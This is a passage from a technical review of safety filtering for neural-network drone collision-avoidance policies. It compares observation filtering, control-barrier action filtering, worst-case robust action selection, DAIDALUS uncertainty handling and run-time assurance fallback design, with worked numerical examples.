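The formula can even make traffic look safer than it did in the original report. If two crossing drones are 50 metres apart on one axis and closing at 20 m/s along it, that axis contributes 50² − 5 × 50 × 20 = −2,500 to h. After the correction, the drones appear to have passed each other on that axis and to be moving apart, so the contribution becomes 34² + 5 × 34 × 20 = +4,556.

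An exact calculation is just as easy. For a given closing speed c on one axis, h is lowest when the gap is αc/2, so the software should move the gap towards that value and stop there. In this example αc/2 is 50 metres, so no correction is needed. With α = 20 seconds, αc/2 would be 200 metres, and the published formula would overshoot much earlier in an encounter.

With several intruders, the equations produce a separate ownship position for each one, but the policy's input has room for only one position, and the paper doesn't say which one the policy receives. Leaving the ownship in place and moving each intruder by the combined amount would give the same distances with a single ownship position.

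### Why overriding the policy did not help

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The barrier condition covers only the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds. An override can interrupt such a sequence. Observation filtering lets the policy complete it, based on a more cautious estimate of the traffic.

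The crossing example supports this explanation and adds to it. Both drones brake because their filters do not coordinate and each follows the rule that it should preserve its own margin. A shared policy can learn different actions for the drone that arrives first and the one that arrives second.

The effect of α is also consistent with this. Larger values made action filtering worse, while observation filtering performed about the same for α from 1 to 20 seconds. Zongo and Wei argue that a large α makes the condition fail in harmless encounters, so the filter interrupts more manoeuvres. The overshoot in the position formula also grows with α and may be another reason. With α at 20 seconds, action filtering did worse than no filter according to the text, but only came close to the unfiltered rate according to the figure caption.

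That trend suggests that action filtering at α = 1 second may have reduced NMACs somewhat, since the paper describes those rates as "moderate" and says they approached the unfiltered level only at 10 seconds. The comparison also tested only one hand-written barrier, added after training, with three possible actions and no way to turn or climb, so it doesn't show that every action filter fails. The paper cites other work in which training the barrier and policy together gave good results.

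### What the formal guarantee needs

One potential advantage of action filtering is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) give the standard result in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. If the system starts with h at or above zero, and the controller always chooses an action that satisfies the barrier condition, h never becomes negative. For drones, that would mean no NMACs, whatever the neural network recommended.

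The guarantee rules out NMACs, but the action filter still had some in the July simulations, where several of the guarantee's conditions were not met.

The first is that a suitable action must always exist. In the crossing example, none remained after two seconds without braking. Zongo and Wei report that such cases made up a negligible share of decisions, but 65 drones deciding once a second for about 500 seconds make over 32,000 decisions per episode. At 0.67 NMACs per episode, if neither drone had a passing action in the last ten seconds before each NMAC, only about 13 decisions, or 0.04 per cent, would be affected. The share of dangerous encounters with no passing action would be more informative.

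The filter must also predict the next state correctly, but it assumes that the intruder holds its speed. The intruder runs the same software and may brake or accelerate by 2.57 m/s.

Finally, when the true state is uncertain, one action has to be safe in every state that fits the report. Dean and colleagues write this as

max over u of min over x of [rate of change of h + a(h)] ≥ 0,

where u is the action, x ranges over all the possible true states, and a(h) sets how fast the margin may shrink. Zongo and Wei check only the state with the lowest h, which is not always the state in which an action is most likely to fail.

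For example, suppose two crossing drones have a reported gap of 104 metres on each axis, which the formula reduces to 20 metres. If both fly at 20.4 m/s, holding speed passes the check at 20 metres because the drones would be past each other a second later. But if the reported positions are correct, holding speed actually fails the check, so the filter would approve the wrong action. Although h is already negative by this point and the guarantee no longer holds, the filter is still supposed to move the drones back towards safety.

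Dean and colleagues avoid checking every state by adding a safety allowance to the condition. The allowance grows with the largest possible state error and with the strength of the control action, since a strong action based on a wrong position can do more harm. They demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway. They also note that when no action satisfies the condition, designers often let the controller break it at a high penalty. This keeps the software running, but the guarantee doesn't apply while the condition is broken.

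The error bound is still an assumption. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes this kind of barrier's guarantee as valid only when the bound is known. If a spoofer moves a reported position by 300 metres, the error exceeds a 42-metre bound, so the proof would not cover that encounter.

### Letting the network compare worst cases

A third method keeps the network's judgement but considers the whole uncertainty set. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, choose the action with the best worst-case score:

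a* = argmax over a of min over s of Q(s, a).

The software passes upper and lower limits for each input through the network, layer by layer, to get a guaranteed lower limit on Q(s, a), the score of action a in state s. In a simulation of a robot avoiding a pedestrian, this reduced collisions under random noise and deliberate attacks. One decision took about 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary network.

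The guarantee covers the network's scores, not collisions, so if the network wrongly scores a dangerous action as safe, the lower limit will also indicate that it is safe. Like the weighted average in ACAS X, the method needs scores for actions, which PPO does not provide. Everett and colleagues suggest instead ranking actions by the lowest value of each one's raw output, from which the policy's action probabilities are calculated, but these outputs don't measure how much harm a wrong choice would do. Nobody appears to have tested this method on aircraft separation.

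### Choosing the uncertainty bound

If the bound is too small, dangerous errors go uncorrected. In the July study, with an R_max of 0.1, NMAC rates were close to those without the filter once the actual intensity reached 0.25. A bound that is too large makes the policy react to danger that isn't there. With an R_max of 1.0, the policy had more NMACs on exact data with the filter than without it. Everett and colleagues found the same trade-off. Their robot earned the highest reward when the assumed error was close to the actual size of the attack. With a much larger bound, it moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal.

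Zongo and Wei suggest an R_max of about 0.7 to 1.0 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs. Values near 1.0 are hard to reconcile with their own results on exact data, because satellite reception in a city is often good for part of a flight.

Whether the filter helps overall depends on how often the data are degraded. At R_max = 0.7, it prevented 0.17 NMACs per episode at R = 0.25 but added 0.06 on exact data. In a mix of these two conditions, the filter would reduce total NMACs only if more than about 26 per cent of episodes had degraded data. If the degraded episodes were at R = 1.0 instead, the threshold would be 9 per cent. The 0.06 figure is very uncertain, but it is a good reason not to leave a large correction on all the time.

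DAIDALUS, NASA's detect-and-avoid software for unmanned aircraft, takes a better approach by changing the bound as the data change. It multiplies the standard deviations reported for each aircraft's position and velocity by adjustable factors, as Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle explain in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*. It uses a smaller factor for horizontal velocity when the aircraft are far apart, because even a small velocity error would otherwise spread the possible future positions over a very wide area.

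For a drone in the 30-metre accuracy class, σ is 12 metres. A factor of 2 gives a bound of 24 metres, equivalent to an R_max of 0.4, and a factor of 3.5 gives 42 metres, equivalent to an R_max of 0.7. If the errors in two drones' four horizontal coordinates are independent and Gaussian, all four will be within 2 standard deviations 83 per cent of the time and within 3.5 99.8 per cent of the time.

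*Applying Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation Schemes to Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Abramson, Refai and colleagues, 2020) tested the DAIDALUS method in more than 80,000 simulated encounters between an unmanned aircraft flying below 110 knots and a manned aircraft without a transponder or ADS-B. The unmanned aircraft tracked the other with a radar that had a 3 NM range, and had to stay at least 2,200 feet away horizontally or 450 feet vertically. Larger uncertainty mitigation factors reduced the number or severity of separation losses, but they also produced more alerts and more work for the remote pilot.

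DAIDALUS adds "phantom" intruders at possible positions around the reported one and combines the results for all of them, including the original. It can therefore rule out a manoeuvre that would be dangerous if the intruder were at any of those positions. Observation filtering, by contrast, gives the policy only the corrected position, so if the correction overshoots, the policy no longer has the original to compare it with.

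Spoofed position reports can carry normal accuracy values, so the bound on position error has to come from an independent check, such as comparing the reported position with a radar or multilateration measurement.

### The unmeasured cost in delay

Zongo and Wei warn that observation filtering causes earlier and more frequent braking, but they did not measure flight times. The delays could be large. For example, a drone that averages 15 m/s instead of 20 takes 11 minutes to fly 10 km instead of just over 8. If drones keep entering at the same rate, a third more of them will be in the air at once, which creates more encounters to resolve.

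Comparing the filter with MVP at equal delay, as suggested earlier for learned policies, would show whether it uses its extra separation efficiently. The filter might make smaller corrections if combined with a policy trained on adversarial errors, but Zongo and Wei leave that experiment to later work.

### When to hand over to a fallback

No correction helps once the possible position error is as large as the space between aircraft. The system then needs a simple fallback manoeuvre that does not depend on the neural policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to intervene, either switching completely to a backup controller or gradually changing the main controller's commands as the system nears a safety limit.

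In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the gradual approach on a modified F-16. Their software repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. If the simulated flight stays within the limits with plenty of margin and ends in a safe condition, the pilot keeps full control. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes in more of the backup command, and at the limit the software has full control.

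Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the system kept the aircraft within altitude and acceleration limits and inside a geographical boundary, even when the pilot tried to break them. These tests show that such a filter can run on a real aircraft, but they did not involve other traffic or degraded position data.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the method to uncertain positions. It requires the safety margin along the whole simulated backup flight to exceed an allowance for the estimation error. The true backup flight is then also safe, provided the error stays within its bound.

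The same calculation shows how early a drone has to start its fallback manoeuvre. Suppose the fallback is a 10-second climb to a reserved altitude. Two drones crossing at right angles, each at 20 m/s, close at 28 m/s, so they get 283 metres closer during the climb. Adding the 100-metre minimum and up to 119 metres of position error gives 502 metres. The drones detect each other at only 500 metres, so the climb would have to begin as soon as they detect each other. A five-second climb would need 360 metres, leaving the policy about five seconds to resolve the conflict first.

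The system should therefore switch before the last usable moment, and for reasons that the software can check:

- The backup manoeuvre would no longer keep the required margin if it started one decision later.
- An aircraft's uncertainty has grown beyond the largest bound used in testing, or its reports have stopped for too long.
- Two independent position sources differ by more than their combined bounds.
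- No available action passes the safety check.

Switching back from the fallback to the policy needs its own rule, because noisy data can otherwise make the system alternate between the two. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) distinguishes "latched" designs from those that can switch back and forth frequently. Under the detect-and-avoid standards that Abramson and colleagues describe, an alert must last at least four seconds unless a more serious one replaces it, and the software may wait until several recent checks agree before it issues an alert. But waiting for agreement lets the aircraft get closer, by 113 metres in four seconds for the crossing drones. It is safer to switch to the fallback promptly and wait for several good reports before switching back.

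A fallback must also handle cases where it starts too late to prevent a loss of separation. When DAIDALUS finds no manoeuvre that keeps the required separation, it switches to guidance for regaining separation, choosing manoeuvres that increase the distance at closest approach. Large uncertainty bounds can trigger this recovery guidance too early, when an ordinary manoeuvre would still have worked. Abramson and colleagues therefore aimed for it to appear no more than 20 seconds before the loss of separation.

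During satellite interference, every drone in the area may need the fallback at the same moment. If they all climb to the same reserved altitude, they will still be in conflict. The fallback therefore has to assign different altitudes in advance, for instance one for each route, and drones have to be able to hold them using barometric altitude, without satellite positions.
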